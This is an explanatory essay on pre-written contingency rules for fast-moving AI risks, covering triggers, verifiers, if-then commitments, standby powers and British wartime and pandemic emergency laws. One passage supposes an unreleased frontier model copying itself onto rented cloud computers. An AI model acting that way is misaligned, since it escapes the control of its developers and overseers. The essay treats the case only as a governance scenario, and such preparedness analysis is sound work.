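# Pre-drafted contingency rules for fast-moving AI risks

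## What a contingency rule consists of

A contingency rule is written in advance and takes effect only once a stated condition is met. Under a town's flood plan, for example, officials close the barriers and evacuate low-lying streets when the river passes a marked height, without having to debate the decision that night. In AI governance, contingency rules appear in policies in which companies promise extra protections once a model can do certain dangerous things, in legal duties that begin at a threshold, and in proposals for emergency powers to stop an AI system.

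Much of the interest in such rules comes from the pacing problem, the gap between how fast a technology changes and how fast legislatures can write law for it. One measure of AI's speed is the "time horizon" estimated by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. In January 2026, METR estimated that this horizon had doubled about every 131 days for models since 2023 (METR, 2026). EU laws that passed at first reading in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term took 17 months on average, and those that went to a second reading took 39 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). At METR's rate, the horizon would grow about sixteenfold in 17 months and roughly five-hundredfold in 39.

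Those multiples are rough. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are tidier than real work. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Newer evidence does not suggest a slowdown. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count over 1,200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law, but a legislature that passes many laws can still act too late on a particular capability.

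Most of the technical terms used here appear in the glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, though definitions differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a system as frontier if it is within a fixed lag, such as a year, of the state of the art, while *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the term by capability and sets no numerical threshold for a model's size or training. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its answers. Anyone who has a copy of them has the model. Training compute is the amount of calculation used in training, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. A safeguard is a measure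 that lowers the risk from a model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests or security that protects the weights from theft.

### The parts, in one invented rule

Suppose a country adopts the following rule, which is invented and simpler than any real one:

> If the national AI testing institute finds that a model completes at least 6 of 10 standard hacking exercises without human help, the developer may offer the model only to vetted customers, starting the day the institute publishes its finding. The restriction ends when the institute finds that ordinary users can get the model, with its safeguards switched on, to complete no more than 2 of the 10 exercises.

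| Part | What it is | In the invented rule |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | The quantity or event that someone observes | The number of exercises the model completes without help |
| Threshold | The value of the indicator at which the condition holds | 6 out of 10 |
| Verifier | Whoever establishes that the indicator has reached the threshold | The testing institute |
| Activation | The step that puts the dormant rule into effect | Publication of the finding |
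| Prepared measure | What the rule requires or permits once it is in effect | Sale to vetted customers only |
| Switch-off | The condition or decision that ends the measure | No more than 2 out of 10 for ordinary users, with safeguards on |

The indicator and the threshold make up the trigger. An indicator can be an event instead of a score. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a country must notify the organization of even a single case of smallpox, so the threshold is one case. A trigger can also combine several indicators. The EU's rules on computer failures in finance, for example, use the share of clients affected, the length of the outage and the financial loss.

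Suppose experts think the real danger begins at around 8 exercises out of 10. The threshold of 6 then leaves a buffer, so the trigger fires before a model reaches the dangerous level. The buffer is useful because tests can understate a model's abilities. The same weights may do better with a cleverer prompt or more tools.

The verifier is easy to leave out of a draft, but a trigger without one is close to useless. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew up criteria for when an AI incident should go to international responders, then tested them on ten incidents. They found that the triggers depended on definitions (what counts as an incident, how to score a harm), which in turn depended on data, and that a gap in the definitions or data disabled everything that relied on them. For example, a developer may see its model help someone with a weapon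 but be unable to see what that person does next. If the trigger requires confirmed harm, the developer cannot show that the condition holds, even though it is the only party with early evidence.

The switch-off condition is harder to set than the flood plan's, because rivers fall but a finished model does not become less capable while its weights stay the same. A rule that ended only when the score dropped back below 6 would never end. In the invented rule, switch-off therefore depends on what ordinary users can extract once the safeguards are working. Gomez and colleagues describe a related problem with harms that are continuous and worldwide, such as psychological harm from chatbots. A trigger that fires whenever such a harm is present fires permanently, so they suggest watching for an abnormal change in its rate, severity or distribution instead.

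### Four forms

Contingency rules differ most in how much work remains when the condition is met. The vetted-customers rule could take any of four forms.

As a shelf draft, the rule is a bill that officials have written but the legislature has not enacted. When the institute publishes its finding, Parliament has not yet voted on the bill and can still amend, delay or reject it. The developer has no obligations under it until Parliament enacts it.

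If the rule is a standby power, it is already law, but the minister *may* restrict sales once the institute has made its finding, and can decline to. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) seems to describe something close to this when it says that governments must be prepared to halt the development of exceptionally capable systems in response to worrying capabilities, until adequate protections are ready.

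As written, the invented rule is an automatic trigger that publication activates without any further decision. In the same paper, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues call for policies of this kind, with strict requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones. The verifier still has to judge what "without human help" means and whether a borderline sixth exercise counts, knowing exactly what will follow from the answer.

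The last form is the if-then commitment, in which the developer itself promises to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay deployment or development if the safeguards aren't ready. The standard account is Holden Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, though Karnofsky credits the phrase to an earlier paper, and Bengio, Hinton and colleagues were already using it in 2023. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) write in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that such a commitment fixes who acts and how without a prediction of when.

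Karnofsky works through an example about weapons of mass destruction. The triggering capability, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is that the model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This person is assumed to have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. If a model has that capability, the developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. The developer may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights, since anyone with the weights could undo the model's training to refuse. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy nor store the model, which in practice probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

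Of the components in the table, this example describes the trigger and the prepared measure in detail. It only implies the switch-off, because the pause ends when the protections are ready and the protections last as long as the model does. It leaves open who the verifier would be. Karnofsky notes that existing company policies mention boards and outside audits, and expects that the approach will eventually need qualified external auditors and supporting regulation.

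As written, an if-then commitment leaves as little to decide as an automatic trigger, but it takes effect only if the developer keeps it, and the developer can usually rewrite it. Some commitments also contain an escape clause, which releases the developer in stated circumstances. Karnofsky gives the example of a rival that has made no such promise and is close to building a more capable model. A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer publishes a set of these commitments for its most advanced models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

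It is clearer to reserve "if-then commitment" for the voluntary promise, although that report's glossary also counts regulations, and Karnofsky allows that regulators could enforce such commitments. Once a regulator can enforce the promise, whether the developer keeps its word is no longer the main worry, and the arrangement has become an automatic trigger or a standby power.

### Neighbouring devices

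A contingency rule provides for a situation that has not yet arrived, but many laws with thresholds apply to existing cases. A law that requires a special licence for heavy lorries, for example, covers lorries that were already on the road when it passed. Compute thresholds can be either kind. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to present systemic risk, and US Executive Order 14110 (which President Trump revoked in 2025) set reporting thresholds at 10²⁶, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) records. If a legislature sets such a threshold above the training compute of every existing model, it has written an automatic trigger. Once new frontier models routinely exceed the threshold, it becomes a size category like the one for heavy lorries, even though the law has not changed.

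A sunset clause makes a law already in force lapse on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The proposal by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues is again the borderline case, because its automatic requirements would relax if AI progress slowed. But the relaxation depends on the state of AI, not on the calendar, and the requirements could return if progress picked up, so the proposal belongs with contingency rules, though its condition for switching off is unusually explicit.

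Governments also improvise emergency powers after the event. Mengesha and colleagues cite work by the think tank Chatham House on the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, in which the response networks formed during the crisis rather than before it. Some cases fall between improvised and standby powers because the government applies an old, general power to a new problem. In one scenario in their paper, an unreleased frontier model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. A government facing this might invoke a broad, decades-old emergency statute to order the cloud company to shut the machines down. The power would have existed beforehand, so this would not be pure improvisation. But nobody would have written down which observation should prompt the order or what the order should contain, and officials would have to invent both within hours. The statute,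 or regulations under it, would have to name the condition and the measure to count as a standby power in any useful sense.

Finally, general capacity building means acquiring people, information and authority that would help in many situations, without tying them to a trigger. Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, argues for a strategy of this kind called "radical optionality". Governments would hold off on restrictive regulation for now, leaving open when to regulate, while they build up expertise, reporting requirements and whistleblower protections so that they can regulate competently if transformative systems arrive.

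The planning method of Mengesha and colleagues comes closer to a contingency rule. They rate the capabilities a government would need across a wide range of AI crises, and they state that the method does not specify triggers. However, they want governments to revisit the list whenever monitored conditions cross signposts agreed in advance. Such a signpost has an indicator and a threshold, so it is a trigger, but crossing it only leads to a review of the plan. If crossing it also released money or moved staff, the plan would contain a contingency rule.

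## The argument for writing rules before they are needed

A legislature that writes a rule for a situation that may never arrive spends time it could use on present problems, and knows less than it will later. Advocates of contingency rules think the effort is worth it anyway, for four reasons:

1. Serious harm may follow the first clear sign of a danger sooner than a legislature can make law.
2. People who disagree about whether the danger is near can still agree on what to do if it comes.
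3. People draft better rules in calm than in panic.
4. Safeguards take a long time to build, and a requirement that developers can see coming gets the work started.

The argument depends most on the claim about speed. If harm reliably arrived years after a clear warning sign, governments could wait for the sign and then legislate with better information. The claim about agreement matters less, since a determined majority can pass a rule over objections.

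### How quickly harm could follow a sign

Nobody knows how long the gap between warning sign and harm would be for the AI dangers that worry people most, because those harms have not happened. The evidence is mostly about capabilities, which can advance a long way while a legislature works on a single law, judging by METR's time horizons. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes a capability that arrived before any rule for it. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, many of them critical. Winter and Bullock think a developer could probably have legally released a similarly capable model to the public without warning.

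Before a dangerous capability causes harm, somebody who wants to do damage has to get hold of the model and succeed, which takes time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates the demonstration of a capability from its deployment and from its effects on society, which may come much later. It recommends that security rules respond to the demonstration, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern before anyone can buy it. A thief could take the weights soon after training ends, so the gap between demonstration and harm might be very short. Job losses, by contrast, would show up in regular statistics, and a legislature would probably have time to respond. The claim about speed is therefore much stronger for weapons and cyberattacks than for employment or education.

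A good safety record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that the space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before the 1986 disaster, and that this record was one reason engineers neglected the warnings before the tenth launch.

The word "clear" causes more problems. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a crossed threshold. A legislature that insisted on a clear sign could hear many such announcements without acting. Anyone drafting a trigger beforehand must decide how much doubt is enough to set it off. However, a rule triggered by doubt will sometimes restrict a harmless model.

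### Agreement between people who disagree

Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper argues that people who disagree about what AI will be able to do can still support the same if-then commitment. Suppose one person expects that AI will soon be able to talk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and another expects that it never will. The first can support a commitment about that capability because they expect it to produce strong safeguards soon, and the second because they expect it to require little more than periodic tests. The AI newsletter Transformer calls the approach "worldview-agnostic" for this reason.

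Some evidence suggests that the idea appeals to people on different sides of the debate over AI regulation. In 2024, seventeen researchers who wanted a high standard of evidence for far-reaching AI rules called for a blueprint that would match policy responses to conditions that might arise in society. Transformer points out that this closely resembles an if-then commitment. But Casper and colleagues find the proposal too vague to work, and the blueprint is easy to endorse because it has no entries yet.

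Agreeing on a rule gets harder once it includes specific numbers. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disputes over where a threshold lies, or over whether a model has crossed it, can block joint action. Climate research offers some experimental evidence. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes laboratory games in which players spend their own money to keep the group from crossing a threshold beyond which everyone suffers heavy losses. Groups coordinated well when they knew the threshold, but coordination collapsed when its location was uncertain. Even then, players cooperated more than in games with no threshold.

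It isn't obvious which of these games AI resembles. Once a statute sets the score at which a duty begins, every developer knows that score. But nobody knows the score at which the real danger begins. That kind of uncertainty ruined coordination in the games, and legislators would have to argue about where the danger begins when they chose the statutory score.

The expected cost to a sceptic of agreeing to the rule also depends on how accurate the test is. Suppose, hypothetically, that compliance would cost a developer $1 billion once the rule took effect, and that the sceptic thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the danger is real. With a perfect test, the expected cost is $20 million plus the cost of testing. If the test has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no danger, that adds roughly another $100 million. So a sceptic could reasonably accept the rule in principle and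 still fight hard over the test.

Karnofsky concedes that testers will probably never be able to fully rule out that a model has a dangerous capability, and that people who think the risks are huge and imminent may find no version of the framework conservative enough.

### Calm and panic

It is plausible that people draft better rules in calm periods, but the support for this is mostly argument, not measurement. Winter and Bullock discuss a scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, in which the US government suddenly realises that it must take over the development of transformative AI. They compare this to a student pulling an all-nighter before an exam. They expect that an unprepared government would regulate too harshly, or so incompetently that it harmed industry without helping the public.

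Legislators can leave difficult details unsettled even when they aren't in a hurry. US lawmakers have been asking for AI "kill switches" with no emergency under way, but in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) finds it dangerously unclear who would pull the switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified.

People who draft early also know less. The US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and Winter and Bullock say the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. They also discuss SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a state-of-the-art reasoning model. The final training run for its base model apparently cost less than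 $6 million. If the bill had become law, California would have needed a new statute to change the threshold.

Winter and Bullock would leave such definitions to an agency, which can update them faster than a legislature can. This division of labour seems sensible. Legislators can decide before a crisis who makes the decisions, what powers that person has and how a company can appeal, since none of this depends much on the next model. The agency can set the number later, when it has better information, though this gives officials more discretion and developers less certainty.

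### Lead times

A commitment can help a developer plan. If it expects its models to reach a dangerous capability in a certain number of years, Karnofsky explains, it can staff its teams so that secure storage and defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) are ready by then. Anthropic reported that its security, trust and safety, and other teams had to greatly expand hiring to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next safety level in time. Winter and Bullock estimate that governments also need years to recruit scarce experts, establish secure testing and design flexible legal powers.

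However, a future requirement prompts developers to start this work only if they expect it to bind them. A shelf draft gives a company little reason to hire anyone, because the legislature may never pass it. A company's published promise may do more, but the company can revise it, as Anthropic (2026) did in February when it issued the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The requirement also has to be achievable. If a developer sees no way to build the safeguard in time, it may find it easier to dispute that the trigger has been met.

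### An invented timeline

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a testing institute finds a clear sign of a dangerous capability 6 months before serious harm begins. Drafting a rule takes 6 months, and the legislature takes another 12 to adopt it. Implementation, which includes hiring inspectors, writing test procedures and building safeguards, takes 9 more.

| What exists when the sign appears | Work still to do | Protection in place after | Compared with the harm |
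|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Drafting, adoption, implementation | 27 months | 21 months late |
| Shelf draft | Adoption, implementation | 21 months | 15 months late |
| Automatic trigger | Implementation | 9 months | 3 months late |
| Automatic trigger, with 6 months of implementation already done | The rest of implementation | 3 months | 3 months early |

The 27 months are not far-fetched. Transformer worries about legislation that takes another 24 months after a model crosses a tripwire.

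Drafting the rule in advance cuts the unprotected period from 21 months to 15, and also enacting it in advance cuts the period to 3. That is a large gain against a continuing wave of cyberattacks, but if the harm is a single catastrophe, protection that arrives 3 months late is no better than protection that arrives 21 months late. For protection to arrive in time, the government and developers would have to do much of the implementation before the sign appears, or the automatic rule would need a buffer, with a trigger that fires 3 months before the sign.

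Allowing 12 months for adoption may be too pessimistic, since legislatures can pass emergency acts in days. If adoption took a week, the shelf draft would produce protection in a little over 9 months, almost as fast as the automatic trigger and without committing anyone beforehand. Even starting from nothing would take only about 15 months. A shelf draft is therefore a good option where the legislature will move quickly. But passing a law quickly doesn't immediately supply trained inspectors, and all of these versions would still miss the 6-month mark.

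The result also depends on the 6 months. With 30 months between the warning sign and the harm, a government could start from nothing and finish in time. With two weeks, only safeguards already working would help. The automatic trigger makes the clearest difference when the gap is between 9 and 21 months, which is long enough for it to take effect but too short for the shelf draft.

### Waiting, or regulating now

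The case for waiting is stronger than the timeline suggests, because many AI harms are unlike the one in the example. Rinehart (2025), in *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists*, borrows the idea of a real option from finance. A real option gives a company the right, but not the obligation, to invest later, and this flexibility has value while the future is uncertain. A regulator that waits can likewise act later on better information. Existing law applies in the meantime. Rinehart points to the US Justice Department's win against Meta over bias in housing advertisements, and to the Federal Trade Commission's settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over unfair algorithms.

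Those harms surface case by case, and courts can respond to them the same way. The argument is much weaker for a danger that moves faster than the law. If harm takes 6 months and legislation takes 27, a government that waits for the warning sign before legislating loses the choice it was trying to preserve. A dormant rule keeps much of what Rinehart values, since its main burden begins only when the new information arrives. But it gives up some flexibility, because the legislature has committed itself to one response and regulatory regimes are often hard to change once they exist.

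Other people want strict rules in force immediately. The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal published on December 4, 2026 by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, would require independent safety testing before anyone used or deployed the AI systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones outright. The advantage of such a rule over any trigger is that it works even if nobody spots the warning sign in time. But it also imposes burdens from the start, including on systems that would have turned out harmless.

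Winter and Bullock reject the strictest form of the precautionary principle, which would require developers to prove a system safe before building it, because regulation can do more harm than the risk it addresses. They take more seriously the argument that a small chance of extinction outweighs any finite benefit. They reply that AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or nuclear war, and that research would continue in authoritarian states if democracies restricted it. They don't think anyone can yet determine scientifically whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and they base their own preference on the rough rule of thumb that new technologies have usually been good for society in the long run. A reader who gives more weight to the exceptions could reasonably prefer the stricter course.

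### Building capacity without fixing the rules

Winter and Bullock's own strategy, radical optionality, starts from four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that transformative AI, meaning AI at least as consequential as the agricultural or industrial revolution, will arrive within ten years.
- Its capabilities, benefits and risks, and the best ways to handle them, are profoundly uncertain.
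- A technology this powerful, with major national security uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait for the technology to arrive.

These assumptions lead them to put capacity before restrictions. The "radical" part is the budget, because they would have governments spend almost without limit on measures that might help and do not slow innovation, even when the money has a 95 percent chance of being wasted.

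Winter and Bullock consider four objections. One is that an agency given new powers will look for reasons to use them. They accept this danger, but answer that elected bodies can supervise the agency and that most of their measures gather information instead of restricting anyone. Another objection is that flexible agency powers weaken democratic legitimacy. They reply that an unprepared government is more likely to resort to something truly undemocratic, such as a secret crash programme. They also discuss whether private governance could work instead, and note that the leading proposals for it still need a competent public office to oversee the private regulators.

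The objection they take most seriously is that a government could abuse its new capacity to entrench itself or punish its enemies, so they do not propose broader emergency powers. Their example is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War. As they saw it in April 2026, the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime against a domestic company over a contract negotiation. Yet a government might need these same powers in a real emergency. A well-drafted trigger could help, because a standby power that exists only after an independent body has made a specific finding is harder to misuse than a general one.

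On the invented timeline, more agency capacity shortens drafting and implementation but not adoption. Even if a well-staffed agency cut drafting to 1 month and implementation to 2, the rule would still take 15 months, because the legislature needs 12 to adopt it. Winter and Bullock partly address this by asking for flexible legal authorities in advance, and they list if-then rules among the ways to make regulation flexible. A commenter on Bullock's shorter version of the essay thought it was harder to decide when to use the option. A trigger is one way to make that decision beforehand.

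### Adaptive AI laws

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, the law professor Martin Skladany would extend contingency rules far beyond safety. He proposes that legislatures pass laws now that take effect automatically when AI reaches a given benchmark or has a given effect on society. Some would use a simple trigger, such as a ban on training models on human psychological weaknesses once the models reach a certain level. Others would use a sliding scale, such as taxes on the wealthy that rise as incomes become more unequal. He also borrows the decision tree from machine learning. One branch would provide supplemental unemployment benefits if job losses mounted, and another would improve sick leave and cut corporate subsidies if employment grew.

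In a Financial Times op-ed, *How to legislate for AI in an age of uncertainty*, Skladany suggests that government statistics could supply many benchmarks and that courts could settle disputes over whether a trigger had been met, and notes that US states already have trigger laws on abortion, Medicaid and rent control. Skladany expects that lawmakers would act before problems grew and would have to think through several futures, and that developers would know in advance what rules to expect. Skladany considers voluntary if-then commitments insufficient because they do not cover every developer, carry no penalties and leave a public decision to private companies.

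The employment rules seem the most workable. Statistical offices already publish the figures, and laid-off workers need support whether they lost their jobs to AI or to an ordinary recession. The rules about models are harder because Skladany does not specify which benchmark would trigger them, and a court case over an ambiguous one could easily outlast a 6-month gap. Decision trees also grow quickly. Ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 combinations, far more than any legislature could think through, so a usable law would have to use very few. Skladany also promises developers stability while reassuring lawmakers that they can always amend the rules. Both can be true to a degree, but every amendment makes the rules less stable.

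### The limits Karnofsky concedes

Karnofsky acknowledges that if-then commitments can miss the most important risks, which may not be the ones people are now studying. A commitment about biological weapons does nothing directly about a danger nobody has imagined. The UK's pandemic plans, which Mengesha and colleagues cite, had a milder version of this problem, since they prepared for influenza and did not anticipate how COVID-19 would spread without symptoms. Karnofsky's partial answer is that many threats call for the same safeguards. Strong security for model weights, for example, would help against most dangers that involve a stolen model, including ones nobody has identified yet.

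If-then commitments work best where prevention is feasible and the danger consists of a few discrete catastrophes. For harm that builds up over many small incidents, Karnofsky thinks it may be better to watch for worrying trends and react to them.

The science is also immature. Developers published the first policies of this kind only in late 2023, and in September 2024 Karnofsky described the work as experimenting and prototyping, with tests and safeguards that might look ill-conceived after another year or two. He wrote that if extremely dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years, a period that includes the present, one should not assume that the commitments would be ready to contain them.

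### Whether a dormant rule is an excuse for delay

A legislature could pass a rule whose threshold no model will reach, or whose trigger requires evidence that nobody collects, and then announce that it has dealt with AI. Casper and colleagues describe how industries have used demands for evidence in a similar way, delaying rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change by insisting that the science was not yet settled. They print a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress about AI regulation, and invite readers to guess which is which. The resemblance doesn't prove that today's sceptics are insincere, and Casper and colleagues caution against treating them as a single bloc.

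A contingency rule can also remedy this kind of delay, because whoever writes it has to state what evidence would be enough. Transformer uses this as a test of good faith, arguing that people who really want evidence-based regulation should be willing to name the evidence that would change their minds. Voluntary versions have also contributed to law as well as postponing it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, observes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation, including in California. GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

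The best guide to whether drafters are serious about a rule is probably what it requires while it is dormant. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks and report incidents. They argue that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these produce the missing evidence. If registration turns out to be unnecessary, a few companies will have done some extra paperwork. A ban on selling a dangerous model can therefore lie dormant, but the duty to test for the danger has to apply from the start, because without testing the danger may go unnoticed and the ban may never be triggered.

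## Standby laws and plans in past emergencies

Governments have been writing rules in advance for wars, epidemics, inflation and oil shortages for about a century, so the case for contingency rules can rest on historical evidence instead of invented timelines. The important questions about each rule are whether it was ready when the emergency came, whether anyone activated it, whether officials used it as intended, and what its drawbacks were. The warning signs of an AI emergency may be less public than in these cases. Only a handful of people may know the result of a capability evaluation, whereas anyone in London could see in August 1939 that war was close.

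### Britain's defence regulations

Britain entered the First World War without the laws it would need. According to *Organisation at the Centre*, a chapter of the British official war history, ministers announced in November 1914 that they would interfere with ordinary life as little as possible. When they later had to interfere a great deal, people took them to court and often won.

In 1924, British officials began studying which powers the government would need in another war. By July 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which planned for war in peacetime, had approved a draft Defence Bill and a full code of regulations to go with it. Drafters prepared about forty more bills over the next two years. The War Book, the government's list of steps to take as war approached and broke out, also covered how the government itself would be organized, including a bill, to be passed quickly, that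 would create new ministries.

None of these drafts had a trigger with an indicator and a threshold. Ministers argued about whether to introduce the Defence Bill before an emergency, at its onset or only once fighting had started, and decided the final choice had to depend on events. In April 1939 the Cabinet chose the onset, when civilian evacuation would begin, and agreed to split the regulations into one set for before the outbreak of war and another for after. On 22 August ministers decided to go ahead. Parliament passed the bill in a single day, 24 August, and the King put the first regulations into effect the next day. There were 104, according to the newspaper report *Safety of the Realm (1939)*. Britain declared war on 3 September.

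The pre-drafted law could hardly have worked better, since according to the official history a lack of legal powers never hampered the war effort. But the government still had to decide when to use it. It delayed exchange control, which limits how much money people can move abroad, and the delay cost perhaps £200 million because some of the money had already left.

The rush in August 1939 also left no time for ministers to take a last look at the Home Secretary's power to detain people on suspicion before it took effect, as the planners had wanted. After MPs attacked several regulations that October, the government consulted a committee of all parties and, by the end of November, had dropped some of the more drastic powers, as *Defence of Realm*, a news report in the Papers Past archive, describes. But in November 1941 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that judges could not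 examine whether the Home Secretary's suspicion was reasonable. If the drafters of an AI rule leave the appeal procedure or the limits on an official's discretion until the day of activation, they risk losing those safeguards in the same way.

The drafters made up for incomplete plans by asking for broad powers. Regulation 55 allowed sweeping control of industry while the plans for industry were still elementary. Even so, the government went back to Parliament for about sixty more statutes in the first weeks of the war. The Defence Act did not cover taxation, for example, and ministers thought it wiser to have a full debate on military conscription.

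In May 1940 Parliament took one day to put every person's services and property at the government's disposal. Two months later MPs and peers spent five days arguing over a bill to set up special criminal courts in areas under attack. The bill passed, but the government never used the courts. Planners evidently still liked the general method after the war, because a later War Book, held at The National Archives, again assumed that the government would put a new emergency powers bill to Parliament at the outset.

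### The flu bill behind the Coronavirus Act

In October 2016 the British government ran Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe influenza pandemic. One lesson was that ministers would need legal changes quickly, so officials drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill with clauses for all four countries of the UK. This draft was the initial basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020, according to a government document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023).

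The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* gives the dates. On 5 February 2020 COBR, the government's emergency committee, decided to plan an emergency bill, and two days later officials briefed the health secretary, Matt Hancock, on the flu draft. COBR agreed on the bill's contents on 11 March. The government introduced it on 19 March, MPs first debated it on 23 March, and it became law on 25 March after three sitting days in Parliament.

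The law therefore took seven weeks from COBR's decision, and only the last six days were in Parliament. Much of the rest was spent deciding what the bill should contain and waiting. In February officials assumed that they would not need the law before the end of March. The Inquiry finds this roughly consistent with some of the modelling of when infections would peak, but points out that ministers needed to restrict contact well before the peak. Clara Swinson, the senior health official who had chaired the flu preparedness board, said that without the draft there would not have been enough time to pass the bill. She is probably right, given how much the bill covered, from registering retired doctors to closing schools and financing the furlough scheme.

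Ministers imposed the first Covid-19 lockdown with regulations under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, not the Coronavirus Act 2020. The 2020 Act contained some powers over gatherings but no lockdown power specific to Covid-19, even though Parliament was still debating it when the Prime Minister announced the lockdown. Ministers had already used the 1984 Act on 10 February to detain and isolate arriving travellers if necessary, more than six weeks before the pre-drafted bill became law.

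The 1984 Act was also a standby power, and it had been kept fairly up to date. Professor King told a UK parliamentary committee that it was updated in 2008, after the SARS outbreak. King still considered the 2020 Act necessary, partly because it gave ministers in Scotland and Northern Ireland comparable powers to make regulations. So the flu draft was useful mainly for supporting measures. Its drafters had prepared for staff shortages in the health service and had not expected the government to order the whole population to stay at home.

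Making Covid rules quickly reduced parliamentary scrutiny. By early March 2022 the government had laid 582 Covid-related regulations and orders for England before Parliament. It made 118 of them under an urgent procedure in which a rule takes effect at once and MPs vote on it within 28 days. Some were not urgent in any ordinary sense. On 11 May 2020 ministers advised people to wear face coverings, and on 15 June they made them compulsory on public transport. MPs could have voted on the rule during the five weeks in between.

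The Coronavirus Act had better arrangements for ending or suspending its powers than most emergency laws. Most of its main provisions expired after two years, ministers could suspend and revive individual parts before then, and they had to report to Parliament every two months. The Inquiry wants similar limits on regulations that ministers make under the urgent procedure. These regulations would typically expire within two months.

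### The emergency law that ministers passed over

Britain also had a general emergency statute in 2020. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make regulations for the whole UK without asking Parliament first, and the explanatory notes list an epidemic as an example of an emergency. The government can use this power only if an emergency has happened or is about to, existing law is inadequate, and the need for new provisions is urgent. Regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and even approved regulations lapse after 30 days unless ministers renew them.

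Officials advised against using the Act. Before COBR met on 2 March 2020, they warned that the pandemic might not meet the urgency test, because the peak was probably eight weeks away and guidance told them to prefer a bill if Parliament could pass one in time. A court might therefore strike down any regulations made under the Act. They also thought that using the Act for the first time would be controversial and would "signal lack of grip". COBR concluded that it could not use the Act because there was still time to legislate.

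Hancock later gave the Inquiry two reasons of his own. He thought the Act applied only to unforeseen events, and that its powers lasted just 30 days when a lockdown was likely to last longer. The second reason is weak, because ministers could have renewed the regulations, though they would have had to return to Parliament every month.

The urgency test works perversely in a slow emergency. While the danger is weeks away, ministers have time to pass a bill, so they cannot show urgency. Once it arrives, they have the bill or have found an older law that will do, so they cannot show that existing law is inadequate. Having a draft bill ready makes the standby power even harder to use. An AI capability that improves steadily over several months would cause the same difficulty for any halting power with similar conditions.

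People who have studied the decision disagree about it. Moosavian, a law lecturer at the University of Leeds, argues that the 2004 Act was the best designed law available and that the reasons for neglecting it should not be accepted. An independent commission, in a report published by the Bingham Centre, rejected the Act as a general tool for health emergencies and preferred the public health laws. Politicians also disagreed over devolution. Boris Johnson, the Prime Minister at the time, told the Inquiry that a single UK-wide approach would have been best, while Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's First Minister, said that such an approach would have made Scotland's response less flexible and accountable.

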